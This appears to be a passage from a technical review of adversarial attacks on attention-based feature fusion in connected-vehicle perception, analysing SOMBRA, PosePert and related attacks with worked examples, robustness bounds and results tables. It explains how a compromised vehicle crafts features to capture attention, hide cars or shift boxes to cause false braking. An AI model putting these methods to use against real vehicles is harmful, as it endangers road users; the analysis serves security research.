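shift = (α' − α)(x_a − m) + α' δ

The first term is the attention part, which comes from giving more weight to what the vehicle would have sent without the attack. The second is the value part, which comes from the false numbers.

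In the worked example, m is (1.731, 1, 0.269, 1), and the fused vector moves from (1.576, 1, 0.212, 1) to (1.633, 1.211, 0.155, 1.211). The attention part of this change is (−0.154, 0, −0.057, 0) and the value part is (0.211, 0.211, 0, 0.211). In the first entry the two parts have opposite signs and largely cancel, so a perturbation that maximises the weight need not do the most damage.

An attacker can change the third entry of δ without affecting its attention score, because the ego vector has a zero there. Only the honest neighbour has a non-zero third entry. Suppose that entry is the evidence for a car that the attacker wants to hide. If the attacker sets the third entry of δ to −0.5 and the weights stay at their honest values, the fused third entry falls from 0.212 to 0.106. With the attacker's weight raised to 0.422, it falls to −0.056, and the evidence is gone. If the ego vehicle rejects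 negative numbers, the attacker has to leave its third entry at zero, and the raised weight alone reduces the fused entry to 0.155.

In other entries, lowering the number would hide the car but raising it would increase the score, so the attacker has to choose. Lowering it reduces the score gain by 2ε|x_v,c|/√C compared with raising it, where x_v,c is the ego vector's number in that entry. This reduction is small when x_v,c is close to zero, so with 256 or 384 entries, an attacker can use those where |x_v,c| is large to gain weight and those where it is small to change the content.

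No number in the value part can exceed α'ε, so this part always stays within the budget. The attention part has no such limit because it depends on how much the vehicle's honest vector differs from m. If the compromised vehicle honestly sees something different from the others, raising its weight can move the result by more than ε.

This limits the attack in some cells and helps it in others. If the ego vehicle sees a car clearly and the compromised vehicle's view is blocked, their vectors differ a lot, but the compromised vehicle starts with very little weight. With the earlier vectors and a neighbour that also sees the car, its weight would start at 0.003, and its attention score would have to rise by almost 5.7 points for the weight to reach one half. If the ego vehicle's view is also blocked, the compromised vehicle starts with a weight of 0.468. It can then weaken the other neighbour's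 evidence by sending a stronger version of "empty road", (0, 1.5, 2.5, 0). The fused vector's first number, which is non-zero only for the car, drops from 0.190 to 0.125, although the attacker has not changed that entry in its own vector.

### What happens without a limit on vector length

Statisticians describe an estimator's worst case by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean of n values, because a single extreme value is enough, and about 1/2 for the median (Davies and Gather, 2005, *Breakdown and Groups*).

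AttFusion has a breakdown point of 1/N, meaning that one compromised vehicle can push the fused vector arbitrarily far. When the ego vector is zero, fusion is a plain average, so the attacker can do this without gaining any weight. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved the corresponding result for distributed training, in which a server combines vectors from many workers. If the server uses fixed non-zero weights, one worker who knows the other vectors can force any result. To obtain a vector U from a plain average of N vehicles, the attacker sends N times U minus the sum of the other vectors. For example, if three vehicles are fusing an empty cell and the two honest ones send zeros, the compromised vehicle can produce the car vector (3, 1, 0, 1) by sending (9, 3, 0, 3). Without knowing the other vectors, it can't hit an exact target, but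 it can still push the average arbitrarily far.

If the ego vector is non-zero, the attacker can shift the fused vector in two ways. It can send a long vector in the ego vector's direction. In the worked example, a vector three times the ego vector scores 9, gets 99.7% of the weight and almost replaces the fused vector. The attacker can also add a large number where the ego vector has a zero. Adding 100 to the third entry leaves the score at 2 and the weight at 21.2%, but moves the third entry of the fused vector by about 21.

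Attention limits how far the attacker can push the fused vector in the direction opposite the ego vector. As an attacker's vector pointing that way gets longer, its score falls, and its weight shrinks exponentially while its length grows only linearly. No single vector, however long, can therefore bring the fused vector's score with the ego vehicle more than about 0.28 below that of m. A plain average has no such limit. But the feature space has 80 or 256 dimensions, and the attacker can still move the fused vector without limit at right angles to the ego vector.

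Other ways of combining vectors do better on this measure. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) covers a similar task, in which networks combine feature vectors from neighbouring points in a graph. The paper's soft median, a smooth weighted version of the median, has a breakdown point of about one half.

The breakdown point describes what happens when the receiver doesn't check the numbers it is sent. If the ego vehicle rejects numbers outside a fixed range, the weighted average stays in that range too, so an attacker can't move it arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather note that knowing the range in advance can raise an estimator's breakdown point to 1. But an attacker can still take most of the weight without leaving the range. In the example, the vector (6, 3, 0, 3) took 99.7% of the weight, and it would pass a check for numbers between 0 and 10. Capping the length of vectors,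 or normalising them all to a standard length, restricts the attacker more directly.

### How attention responds to small changes

Breakdown concerns changes of unlimited size. The effect of small changes is usually bounded with a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. If the fusion step had a known Lipschitz constant valid for all inputs, the shift would be at most that constant times the length of δ.

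Dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* by setting one vector to zero, so that its query gives every participant equal weight, and then changing that vector slightly. If the other vectors are far apart, a tiny change to the query can move most of the weight from one to another, and the output changes sharply. The output changes faster the further apart the other vectors are, and there is no limit to how far apart they can be.

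Their proof works by changing the query, which in fusion is the ego vehicle's own vector. The compromised vehicle can't change that vector, but it can make the ego vehicle hypersensitive to noise in it. Suppose three vehicles share a cell, the ego vector is (0.01, 0, 0, 0), the neighbour sends zeros, and the compromised vehicle sends (1000, 0, 0, 0). The compromised vehicle's score is 5 and its weight is 0.987. If sensor noise changes the ego vector's 0.01 to −0.01, that score becomes −5 and the weight 0.003. Kim and colleagues warn that training can be unstable when some inputs are near zero and others are large. A vehicle with a blocked view and a neighbour with strong features could produce the same combination.

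With the ego vector fixed, the problem becomes simpler. For a small δ,

change in x_fused ≈ αδ + α(1 − α)(x_a − m)(x_v · δ) / √C

The two terms are the value and attention parts again. The general derivative in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) reduces to this expression when only one vector other than the query changes. There is still no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. If x_a moves at right angles to x_v, the weight stays the same while x_a − m grows without limit, and the second term grows with it. When the ego vector is zero, the second term vanishes and the constant is exactly 1/N. Even then, a single vehicle can move the result arbitrarily far by sending a long enough vector, so a small Lipschitz constant offers no protection unless something also limits δ.

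Limiting the length of every vector to r restores a constant. Then x_a − m is at most 2r long, α(1 − α) is at most 1/4, and the constant is no larger than

1 + r² / (2√C)

In the worked example, the altered vector is the longest, with r² = 6.75, so the bound is about 2.7. The actual perturbation had length 0.87 and moved the fused vector by 0.31, a ratio of 0.36.

Castin and colleagues prove a more general bound for attention on vectors of limited length. For AttFusion, which has no trained matrices in the fusion step, it becomes

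√3 · ( r⁴(4N + 1)/C + N )^½

With the same numbers, the general bound is about 21. It is much larger because it allows all the vectors, including the query, to change at once and counts the outputs of all N receivers. It grows roughly as √N. Castin and colleagues attribute this growth to the case where many queries attend mainly to one vector, so that changing it changes many outputs. Only one of those outputs matters for a single ego vehicle, but the general bound is relevant to a compromised vehicle whose message reaches the whole group. On real text, the constants they measured grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of vectors. They reached the √N rate with inputs constructed to produce it.

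*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for cross-attention, in which the query comes from a different source than the keys and values. It guarantees a constant for a fixed number of vectors of limited size, but explicitly makes no claim for vectors of unlimited size.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a bound that depends on the attention weights. It has one term for the values and one for the softmax, and the softmax term is small when the weights are nearly equal or when one participant has almost all of them. In the simpler case, the factor α(1 − α) similarly falls to zero when α is 0 or 1. On images, their estimate of the softmax's sensitivity was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for a bound proved by Nair. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review such bounds in *Lipschitz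 Continuity in Deep Learning* and treat the 2025 bound as the latest refinement.

Concentrated attention, which Yudin and colleagues describe as stabilising, can be dangerous in fusion because the weight may be concentrated on the compromised vehicle. Once that vehicle holds nearly all the weight, further changes to δ hardly affect the weights, so the attention term is close to zero. The constant is then small because the attack on the weights has already succeeded. But the value term is αδ with α close to 1, so every change the attacker makes passes into the fused vector at nearly full strength.

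In experiments reported in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), a small classifier with one layer and one head learned to concentrate its attention on a few inputs, and changing a single input could easily reverse its prediction. The effect faded with more heads and layers because different heads concentrated on different inputs. AttFusion has no separate heads, so its fusion step lacks this redundancy.

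### The detector after fusion

These bounds apply only to the fused vector. Whether an attack causes an accident depends on how the detector uses that vector as well as on the size of the shift. Suppose the detector reported a car whenever the vector's third number exceeded 0.1. In the worked example, changing the values but not the weights would leave that number at 0.106, and the detector would still report the car. The full attack lowers it to −0.056, so the detector would miss the car. A detector that relied on the other three numbers would respond differently to the same shift.

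Certifying a decision takes two more quantities. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives the condition for a classifier that follows an attention layer. The margin μ between the winning class and the next must satisfy

μ > 2 · L_h · √n · L_attn · ε

Here L_attn measures how sensitive attention is, n is the number of vectors, L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the layers after attention, and ε limits the total change to the input. If the margin is larger than the right-hand side, no perturbation within ε can change the class. None of the attention bounds gives L_h or the margin for a vehicle detector.

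Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit on L_h, as Luo and colleagues set out. This limit is usually far too high, because a change would grow that much only if every layer amplified it as much as possible and passed it on in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ordinary networks without attention, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

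The detector also uses many cells together, and the attacker can alter all of them. If the fused vector in each of k cells moves by at most D, the whole map can move by up to D√k. This limit is about 7 times D for the roughly 50 cells that Zhang, Zhang and Mao changed to move one car, and about 370 times D for a map of 140,000 cells. A bound that looks tight for one cell may therefore be too loose to certify anything about the whole map. A certificate would also have to cover every step up to the final boxes, including the confidence threshold, where a very small change can determine whether the ego vehicle reports an object.

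## Experiments that steer attention toward one vehicle

The formulas give the weight that a perturbation can gain in one cell. To work, an attack must gain weight across much of the map and make objects disappear. The attacker may not know what the other vehicles will send. Researchers steered attention in image models before anyone tried it on shared vehicle features.

### The precedent in image models

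A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector and compares every square's query with every square's key. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) tested what an attacker can do by controlling the pixels in one small area, called an adversarial patch.

They also explain why earlier attacks made little use of the attention weights. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. That change can act through the values or the weights. In most of the layers they measured, the effect through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax barely responds once a weight is close to 0 or 1. Attacks that followed the gradient therefore mainly changed the values, even where a larger change to the pixels could have changed the weights substantially.

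Attention-Fool adds a second goal: raising the average score between all the queries and the patch's key. This goal uses the scores before the softmax, so it avoids the softmax's weak gradient. In trained networks, the queries often lie close together and far from the keys, so moving one key toward the queries can make it the best match for nearly all of them. In a test with random vectors, the attacker needed a smaller change when the vectors had more entries or when the entries were further from zero on average. This agrees with the limit εμ√C on the score gain.

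On 1,000 photographs, a patch covering 0.5% of the image cut one classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5% without the attention goal and to 2.6% with it. A stronger optimiser cut accuracy to 3.1% without the goal and 0.1% with it. On another classifier, one version of the attention goal made the attack slightly weaker.

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, an object detector, which is closer to the vehicle case. They put the patch near a corner of the image and ignored any boxes that lay mostly on it. For a large version of DETR, mean average precision fell from 54.4 out of 100 to 31.8 under the ordinary attack and to 2.1 when the attack also aimed to capture attention. Aiming only to capture attention, with no reward for missed objects, was enough to lower it to 2.1. A smaller version still scored 29.5 under the attention-only attack and 21.0 when the attack pursued both goals.

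Later attacks applied the idea more widely. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), printed patches optimised only to attract the attention of a robot's control model were enough to raise its failure rate. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this type on detectors relied on a visible patch, and introduces one that spreads small changes over the image instead. In cooperative perception, the attacker needs no patch because the fusion rule already gives it a vector in every cell. It also has to attract only one query per cell, the ego vehicle's.

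### What SOMBRA optimises

Wang and colleagues brought this approach to cooperative perception in 2025 with an attack they call SOMBRA. It has two goals, to which they give equal weight:

- raise the compromised vehicle's attention weight, averaged over all cells of the map;
- raise the detector's predicted probability that there is no object, either in the cells around one chosen target or across the whole map.

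The paper calls the first version targeted removal and the second mass removal. The published formula adds the two terms, but the attacker has to increase the first term and decrease the second, so one of them must have a minus sign.

The removal term acts mainly on cells where the detector still assigns some probability to an object, rather than on cells already scored as empty. Earlier attacks optimised against the target's predicted box, so they needed its coordinates and could not work if the initial prediction missed the target. SOMBRA needs only the target's approximate area, and for mass removal it needs no information about the objects.

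SOMBRA optimises attention weights after the softmax, whereas Attention-Fool optimises the scores before it. Lovisotto and colleagues tested both approaches on image classifiers and found the post-softmax one weaker. The difference is probably smaller in fusion, because a vehicle among three or four rarely starts with a weight as close to zero as one image patch among hundreds, so the softmax still responds to changes in its score. Even so, attention steering may be able to achieve higher success rates than those measured.

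The attacker has the limited knowledge described earlier: the full model and the ego vehicle's previous feature map, but nothing from the other vehicles.

### The test conditions

Wang and colleagues tested the attack against publicly available trained versions of AttFusion, CoAlign, Where2comm and V2VAM, using the test portion of OPV2V. In each scene, the vehicle with the lowest identification number was the ego vehicle and the one with the second-lowest was compromised. They did not test several compromised vehicles working together.

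All the sensor data came from the simulator. The software ran on a computer in a test vehicle, where calculating a perturbation took about 51 milliseconds per frame, short enough to fit within one LiDAR cycle. This supports the claim that an attacker could keep up in real time, but no vehicle exchanged features by radio or used the results to drive. The authors explain that the real-world datasets available to them either had restricted access or included only two connected vehicles. Two vehicles would also be a poor test of attention steering, because the compromised vehicle would often start with about half the attention weight.

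The baseline in the SOMBRA experiments used the removal goal from the earlier attacks by Tu and Zhang and their colleagues. It had the exact positions of the target objects, which SOMBRA does not need, but was otherwise under the same restrictions as SOMBRA. Its results therefore do not measure how well those earlier attacks worked under their original, looser assumptions.

### Hiding one chosen object

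For targeted removal, Wang and colleagues picked a random object in each frame. The table covers objects within the ego vehicle's own line of sight. AP is measured over all objects at a required overlap of 0.5.

| Fusion model | AP without attack | Baseline success | AP under baseline | SOMBRA success | AP under SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.91 | 15.3% | 0.28 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
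| CoAlign | 0.91 | 1.1% | 0.05 | 99.1% | 0.89 |
| Where2comm | 0.91 | 2.6% | 0.11 | 78.2% | 0.20 |
| V2VAM | 0.93 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 97.4% | 0.81 |

An attack succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the target and the frame contains at most two false detections, meaning boxes that overlap no real object. The limit is two because the models produce about that many per frame without an attack. The first condition is strict, since even a badly placed box that overlaps the target counts as a failure. The second makes the baseline look less dangerous than it was. On CoAlign, the baseline succeeded in only 1.1% of frames, but AP fell to 0.05, so the ego vehicle's detections were almost useless. The paper attributes the drop in AP to large numbers of false boxes, which also push a frame over the limit of two.

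The definition of success does not require the other objects to remain visible. On AttFusion and CoAlign, SOMBRA removed one object and left the rest visible, so AP hardly changed. On Where2comm, AP fell to 0.20, so many of SOMBRA's successes there probably removed other objects too.

SOMBRA's success rates barely changed when the target was outside the ego vehicle's line of sight, ranging from 77.8% on Where2comm to 98.8% on AttFusion. One would expect visible objects to be harder to hide, as in the earlier example where the attacker needed a large gain because the ego vehicle saw the car clearly. The similar rates suggest that the attack was stronger than necessary at the tested setting. The paper doesn't report how often the randomly chosen targets went undetected without an attack, although the high AP suggests that this was uncommon.

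The success rate is measured per frame, while a driving system usually tracks objects over time. If frames were independent, an attack with a 99.6% success rate would hide an object for ten frames in a row in 96% of attempts, and an attack with a 78.2% success rate would do so in only 9%. Real frames are not independent, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how long objects stayed hidden or what the ego vehicle would have done.

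In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, repeated targeted removal on AttFusion. SOMBRA removed a single target in 100% of eligible cases, as did the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues. However, they ran the detector on the compromised vehicle's message alone. This confirms that the altered message no longer shows the target, but it does not test whether that message dominates the fused map.

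### Hiding everything, and transfer between models

The strictest measure of mass removal is the share of frames in which the ego vehicle reports no objects. SOMBRA reached 99.95% on AttFusion, 99.8% on CoAlign, 55.2% on Where2comm and 100% on V2VAM. The baseline stayed at or near zero on the first three and reached 99.95% on V2VAM, whose fusion also takes a maximum across vehicles.

Wang and colleagues also report an object removal rate, which compares the number of predicted boxes with the number of real objects. This rate is harder to interpret because false boxes offset missed objects. If a frame has ten cars and the detector misses all of them but reports ten that aren't there, the removal rate is zero. On AttFusion the baseline scored 0.15%, lower than the 3.47% measured without any attack, but that doesn't show whether the detector still found the real cars. The rate is less misleading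 for SOMBRA, since the frames on AttFusion and CoAlign contained almost no boxes of any kind.

Perturbations computed on one model were used against another to test an attacker who doesn't know the ego vehicle's model. The table gives the share of frames with no detections left after the attack.

| Model used to compute the attack | Against AttFusion | Against CoAlign | Against Where2comm | Against V2VAM |
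|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.95% | 99.85% | 99.66% | 99.71% |
| CoAlign | 99.81% | 99.76% | 99.81% | 99.66% |
| Where2comm | 52.14% | 53.46% | 55.24% | 52.05% |
| V2VAM | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 100.00% |

Where2comm looked the most resistant when the attacker optimised against it directly, but perturbations computed on the other three models blinded it in more than 99% of frames. Its 55% under direct attack therefore shows that the attack was hard to compute on Where2comm, not that its fusion is robust. Its selection and confidence steps perhaps make the gradient less useful. He et al. also found that Where2comm's accuracy dropped sharply under other feature attacks, with one compromised vehicle or several.

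The success rate depends almost entirely on which model produced the perturbation, rather than on which model is attacked. Wang and colleagues conclude that SOMBRA exploits a weakness common to attention mechanisms. That may be right, but V2VAM and Where2comm differ from AttFusion in more than their attention, and a perturbation large enough to overwhelm any detector could produce the same pattern. Testing random perturbations of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

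The result also does not cover every unknown model. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* that SOMBRA's transfer tests still start from full access to a source model. Their earlier attack, which had a different goal, transferred poorly to unfamiliar models, especially those with a different backbone, the part of the network that computes the features.

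### What the attention term adds

SOMBRA differs from the baseline in both its new removal goal and its attention goal, so comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the attention goal. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated mass removal with and without the attention term, in groups of two to five vehicles.

Including the attention term increased attack success on all four models, and the difference grew with the number of vehicles. The effect was largest on Where2comm. With five vehicles, close to 100% of frames had no detections when the term was included, compared with below 80% without it. This agrees with the theory, in which the gain needed to hold half the weight rises with the number of vehicles.

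The attention term had little effect on the object removal rate, which stayed between 97% and 100% in all the plotted results, with or without it. With up to five vehicles, the new removal goal alone eliminated nearly all detections, and attention steering mostly eliminated the last few. Much of SOMBRA's advantage over the baseline in small groups may therefore come from the removal goal. However, this test used ε = 0.25, while the main tests used 0.1, where the attention term could matter more.

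### Fifty vehicles at one intersection

If attention steering matters more in larger groups, it should matter most in the traffic jam that Wang and colleagues simulated in CARLA, with 50 connected vehicles at a large intersection. They acknowledge that current radio standards could not carry feature maps from so many vehicles, and present the scenario as a test of scale. The test is also small, since the data file in their public archive, *USENIX Security 25' Cycle2-592-Attention-Exploit-Artifact-Evaluation* (2025), is only 197 megabytes for all 50 vehicles.

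The attacker again computed its perturbation from just two feature maps, its own and the ego vehicle's. The other 48 vehicles then joined the fusion.

| Fusion model | Removal rate without attack | Removal rate, baseline | Removal rate, SOMBRA | Frames with no detections, SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 39.9% | 56.9% | 99.3% | 47.8% |
| CoAlign | 11.0% | 59.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Where2comm | 24.6% | 28.3% | 71.0% | 0% |
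| V2VAM | 1.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first column shows that having many vehicles also dilutes the evidence from honest ones. Without an attack, AttFusion reported about 40% fewer boxes than there were objects. If 50 vehicles have similar scores and only one has a clear view of a car, that vehicle supplies about 2% of the fused vector.

The paper also reports the average attention weight that the ego vehicle gave the compromised vehicle. The published instructions for this measurement use AttFusion. Without the attention term, the weight stayed near the equal share of 1/50. With it, the weight was above 0.9 at ε = 0.1 and still above 0.25 at ε = 0.01. This is the most direct evidence that the perturbation draws attention to the compromised vehicle, because the measurement does not depend on how the detector responds.

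The shares fit the odds rule. Starting from equal weights among 50 vehicles, the compromised vehicle needs a gain of 2.8 points to reach a weight of 0.25 and 6.1 points to reach 0.9. Raising ε tenfold could increase the gain from 2.8 to 28 points, well above the 6.1 needed for 0.9. The same rule explains why the attacker could ignore the other 48 vehicles. A gain of 6.1 points would give the compromised vehicle a weight of 0.998 in a group of two with equal starting scores, and still 0.9 in a group of 50.

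An average attacker share above 0.9 is harder to reconcile with a largely empty map. The attacker cannot gain weight in a cell where the ego vector is zero, so its share there stays at 2%. If the average covers the whole map, at most about 10% of the cells can have a zero ego vector. Either AttFusion's network produces clearly non-zero vectors even for most empty or hidden patches of road, or the average covers only part of the map.

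Giving the compromised vehicle a large weight did not always remove every detection. At ε = 0.1 it supplied over 90% of AttFusion's fused features on average, yet about half the frames still had at least one detection, and most of those had exactly one. The paper does not report removal rates for 50 vehicles without the attention term, so the effect of the extra weight on detection at this scale has to be inferred from the smaller groups.

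### How large the perturbations were

Wang and colleagues say that SOMBRA needs less than 1% of the perturbation strength (ε) of earlier attacks. This percentage is relative to the ε of those attacks and does not mean that the features change by less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues also use ε in two ways. In their theory, it is the largest total change to any number in the feature map. In their experiments, they call it a learning rate and apply it over ten steps, which normally makes it the size of one step. If nothing else limits the total, ten steps of 0.1 can change a number by up to 1. Their appendix gives instructions for rerunning the experiments but doesn't define ε clearly enough to settle which meaning applies.

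The attention shares allow a rough check of whether 0.01 is the total change or the size of each of ten steps. With C = 384, a gain of 2.8 points from a total change of 0.01 would require the ego vector's entries to average about 14 in absolute value. If 0.01 is the size of each step, the total change can reach 0.1 and the required average falls to 1.4. The per-step reading seems more plausible for a network of this kind, but the paper does not report the typical size of the features. An average weight of 0.25 could also come from a quarter of the cells giving nearly all their weight to the compromised vehicle, in which case this calculation would not apply.

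This ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between SOMBRA and the baseline as long as both used ε in the same way. The tenfold uncertainty does make it harder to judge whether a receiver could notice the attack, because a change of 0.1 might disappear among normal variations in the features, while a change of 1 might not.

A receiver could also check more than the size of each change. SOMBRA is designed to raise the attention weight everywhere, so it alters the whole feature map even when the goal is to hide a single car. Liu and colleagues found that this leaves a more distinctive difference between the vehicles' features than attacks that alter only the area around the target do. SOMBRA is stealthy in that the final list of objects looks normal apart from the missing one, but its feature map may be easier to recognise as altered.

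## How much of the weakness is due to attention

SOMBRA works by attracting attention, but compromised vehicles had already deceived fusion networks that don't use attention. Attention may cause the weakness, or only worsen a weakness that all feature sharing has. Designers need to know which, because replacing attention with a plain average would help only if attention were the cause.

### Attacks on networks without attention

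*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacked V2VNet, which averages the messages that vehicles pass each other in a graph. The compromised vehicle could change each number in its feature map by at most 0.1, and it took one gradient step per frame. The attack was designed to cause as many errors as possible anywhere in the scene, by hiding objects and inventing them. Random noise of the same size did no harm.

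The experiments also covered other ways of combining the features. The table gives average precision (AP) at a required overlap of 0.7, with one compromised vehicle in each group. The LiDAR data are simulated from recordings of real streets.

| How the vehicles' features are combined | No attack, 6 vehicles | Attack, 2 vehicles | Attack, 4 vehicles | Attack, 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no graph | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.129 | 0.418 |
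| Graph with mean | 0.929 | 0.076 | 0.523 | 0.762 |
| Graph with median | 0.908 | 0.128 | 0.677 | 0.863 |
| Graph with soft median | 0.925 | 0.215 | 0.614 | 0.850 |

None of these networks uses attention, yet with two vehicles the attack destroyed detection in all of them. Plain averaging did worst. But each additional honest vehicle weakened the attack, as expected when every vehicle's share is fixed at about 1/N.

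Small differences in the table may mean little. With two vehicles, the median is normally equal to the mean, so the gap between 0.076 and 0.128 may come from differences between separately trained networks. The gap between 0.129 and 0.677 with four vehicles is much harder to explain that way.

Part of the weakness comes from how the network is trained rather than from the fusion rule. When Tu and colleagues trained the graph network on attacked messages, its AP under attack with four vehicles rose from 0.523 to 0.900, although it still combined messages by averaging. The protection was strongest against the kind of attack used in training, and AP fell to 0.753 when three of the four vehicles cooperated in an attack.

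Zhang and colleagues then showed that an attacker could hide or invent an object at a chosen location. Their feature attack optimises for overlap with the chosen box and changes the detector's confidence there. It starts from the previous frame's perturbation, so one optimisation step per frame is enough. They also attacked early fusion, where the ego vehicle has no feature vectors to weight. Their presentation includes a picture from the MCity test track that shows an invented object on clear ground, labelled "Stop to yield".

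### Moving a car by a metre

PosePert, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao published in May 2026, compares networks with and without attention more directly. It shifts the perceived position of a real car instead of hiding it. For small shifts, an attacker can't just erase the car and add a fake one beside it, because the two bounding boxes overlap and the changes needed to erase one undo those needed to create the other.

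The compromised vehicle first simulates what a LiDAR would record if the car stood in the false position. It places four imaginary sensors around that position, traces their rays against a 3D model of a car, and runs the resulting points through the ordinary feature network. It then multiplies these features by a scaling factor β and puts them in its own feature map. Finally, a small trained network called PertNet adds a correction. No step is designed to raise an attention weight, and the attacker does not need the other vehicles' feature maps.

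The test used 300 cases from OPV2V, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres and small rotations. An attack succeeded if the detected box overlapped the intended false box by more than 0.5.

| Fusion model | Gradient search | Simulated car | With scaling | With scaling and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 14.0% | 41.7% | 59.3% | 75.0% |
| CoBEVT | 15.1% | 62.0% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| V2VNet | 9.0% | 67.7% | 90.3% | 94.0% |

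Some of these successes probably required no attack. If the false box is half a metre ahead of a 4-metre car's true box, the two still overlap by 0.78, so an accurate detection of the real car can count as a success. The gradient search left the average overlap with the false box unchanged or slightly lower, yet it was counted as successful in 9% to 15% of cases.

V2VNet was at least as easy to deceive as the two attention models, and AttFusion was the hardest. The scaling factor was 3 for V2VNet and 2 for the others, but the order was the same without scaling. Zhang, Zhang and Mao suggest that V2VNet's message passing amplifies altered features. Elsewhere they attribute its tolerance of larger scaling factors to a "more robust fusion mechanism". The first explanation would make V2VNet more vulnerable and the second would make it less so, but the experiment tests neither.

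Honest vehicles made little difference in these small groups. Having one within 10 metres of the target reduced the average overlap with the false box from 0.63 to 0.60.

### Why larger features win

Without scaling, the simulated car often fails to move the detection because honest vehicles send equally strong features for the car's true position. In an example on AttFusion, the overlap with the false box was 0.31 at a scaling factor of β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 1.5. It fell to 0.63 at 2.5 and 0.61 at 3, although the detector became more confident. Across the test cases, AttFusion was most vulnerable at factors of 2 to 2.5. Larger factors produce features unlike any in the training data, and the detector draws distorted boxes.

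Zhang, Zhang and Mao explain the benefit of scaling partly through batch normalisation. These layers subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. On their account, the layers absorb altered features of normal size, but features scaled by 1.5 or more are too large to absorb and reach the detection stage.

Batch normalisation can't be the full explanation. When its statistics are fixed, it only multiplies each number by a constant and adds another, so it has no threshold below which it blocks changes. Other steps could create a threshold, such as setting negative numbers to zero or keeping only the most confident of several overlapping boxes. The ablation varied the scaling and the learned correction but left batch normalisation in place, so it doesn't test this explanation.

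The earlier formula for the shift gives a simpler explanation. Scaling increases the perturbation δ, so it increases the value part, α'δ, under any weighted average. With a plain average, α' stays at 1/N and there is no attention part. In AttFusion, scaling also changes the weight α', which can help or hinder the attacker.

The earlier vectors were (3, 1, 0, 1) for a car and (0, 1, 2, 0) for empty road. The first number in each is the evidence for a car. Suppose the ego vehicle and an honest neighbour see empty road in a cell where the compromised vehicle wants a car to appear.

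| Scaling factor | Attacker's weight in AttFusion | First fused number, AttFusion | First fused number, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 1.40 | 3.0 |

Here attention limits the attack because the false car doesn't resemble what the ego vehicle sees. But attention strengthens the attack in a cell where all three vehicles see the car. Each vehicle starts with a third of the weight. If the compromised vehicle doubles its vector, its weight rises to 0.992, while a plain average would leave it at one third.

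A small shift involves both occupied and empty cells, since the false box covers part of the real car and part of the empty road beside it. The resistance in the empty cells may be one reason AttFusion was the hardest of the three models to deceive. This resistance would also mean that attention can protect against invented objects while making real ones easier to distort.

The benefit of scaling was much smaller on recordings from real vehicles. On V2X-Real, the best factor for AttFusion was only 1.2, and it raised the success rate from 58% to 59%. The learned correction then raised it to 76%.

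### From a shifted box to the brakes

A box half a metre out of place rarely matters in one frame, but a tracking system may treat several such errors as movement. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore limited the shift to 0.5 metres per frame and tested the attack in CARLA on a simulated vehicle that detected objects, predicted their movement and controlled its own speed.

In 12 runs, the attacker made a car in the next lane appear to move into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked without reason in 9 of them. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In 10 other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane and the attacker made it appear to be out of the way. The ego vehicle braked late in 4 of these, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, it came within 0.1 seconds of hitting the obstacle at 22 km/h.

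These runs link false features to dangerous driving in simulation, but they can't show how much attention contributed, because all of them used AttFusion. The compromised vehicle was also the ego vehicle's only partner, so no honest neighbour could supply conflicting features.

The replayed OPV2V recordings do allow a comparison, although the ego vehicle could not react in them. The attacker had full access to the ego vehicle's prediction model. The target's predicted path came within 3 metres of the ego vehicle in 24.5% of scenarios with AttFusion, 38.2% with CoBEVT and 46.1% with V2VNet, which does not use attention and again did worst.

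### Why V2VAM fell to the ordinary attack

V2VAM uses attention, but it was the only model in the SOMBRA experiments that the baseline attack, which has no attention term, could blind almost completely. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the element-wise maximum that V2VAM takes across vehicles.

Taking the maximum can't reduce the evidence for a car, but an attacker can still hide the car by adding evidence against it. Suppose the honest vehicles supply (3, 1, 0, 1) and the detector reports a car when the first number exceeds the third. If the compromised vehicle sends a 5 in third place, the maximum is (3, 1, 5, 1). The first number is still 3, but the third is now larger, so the detector reports empty road.

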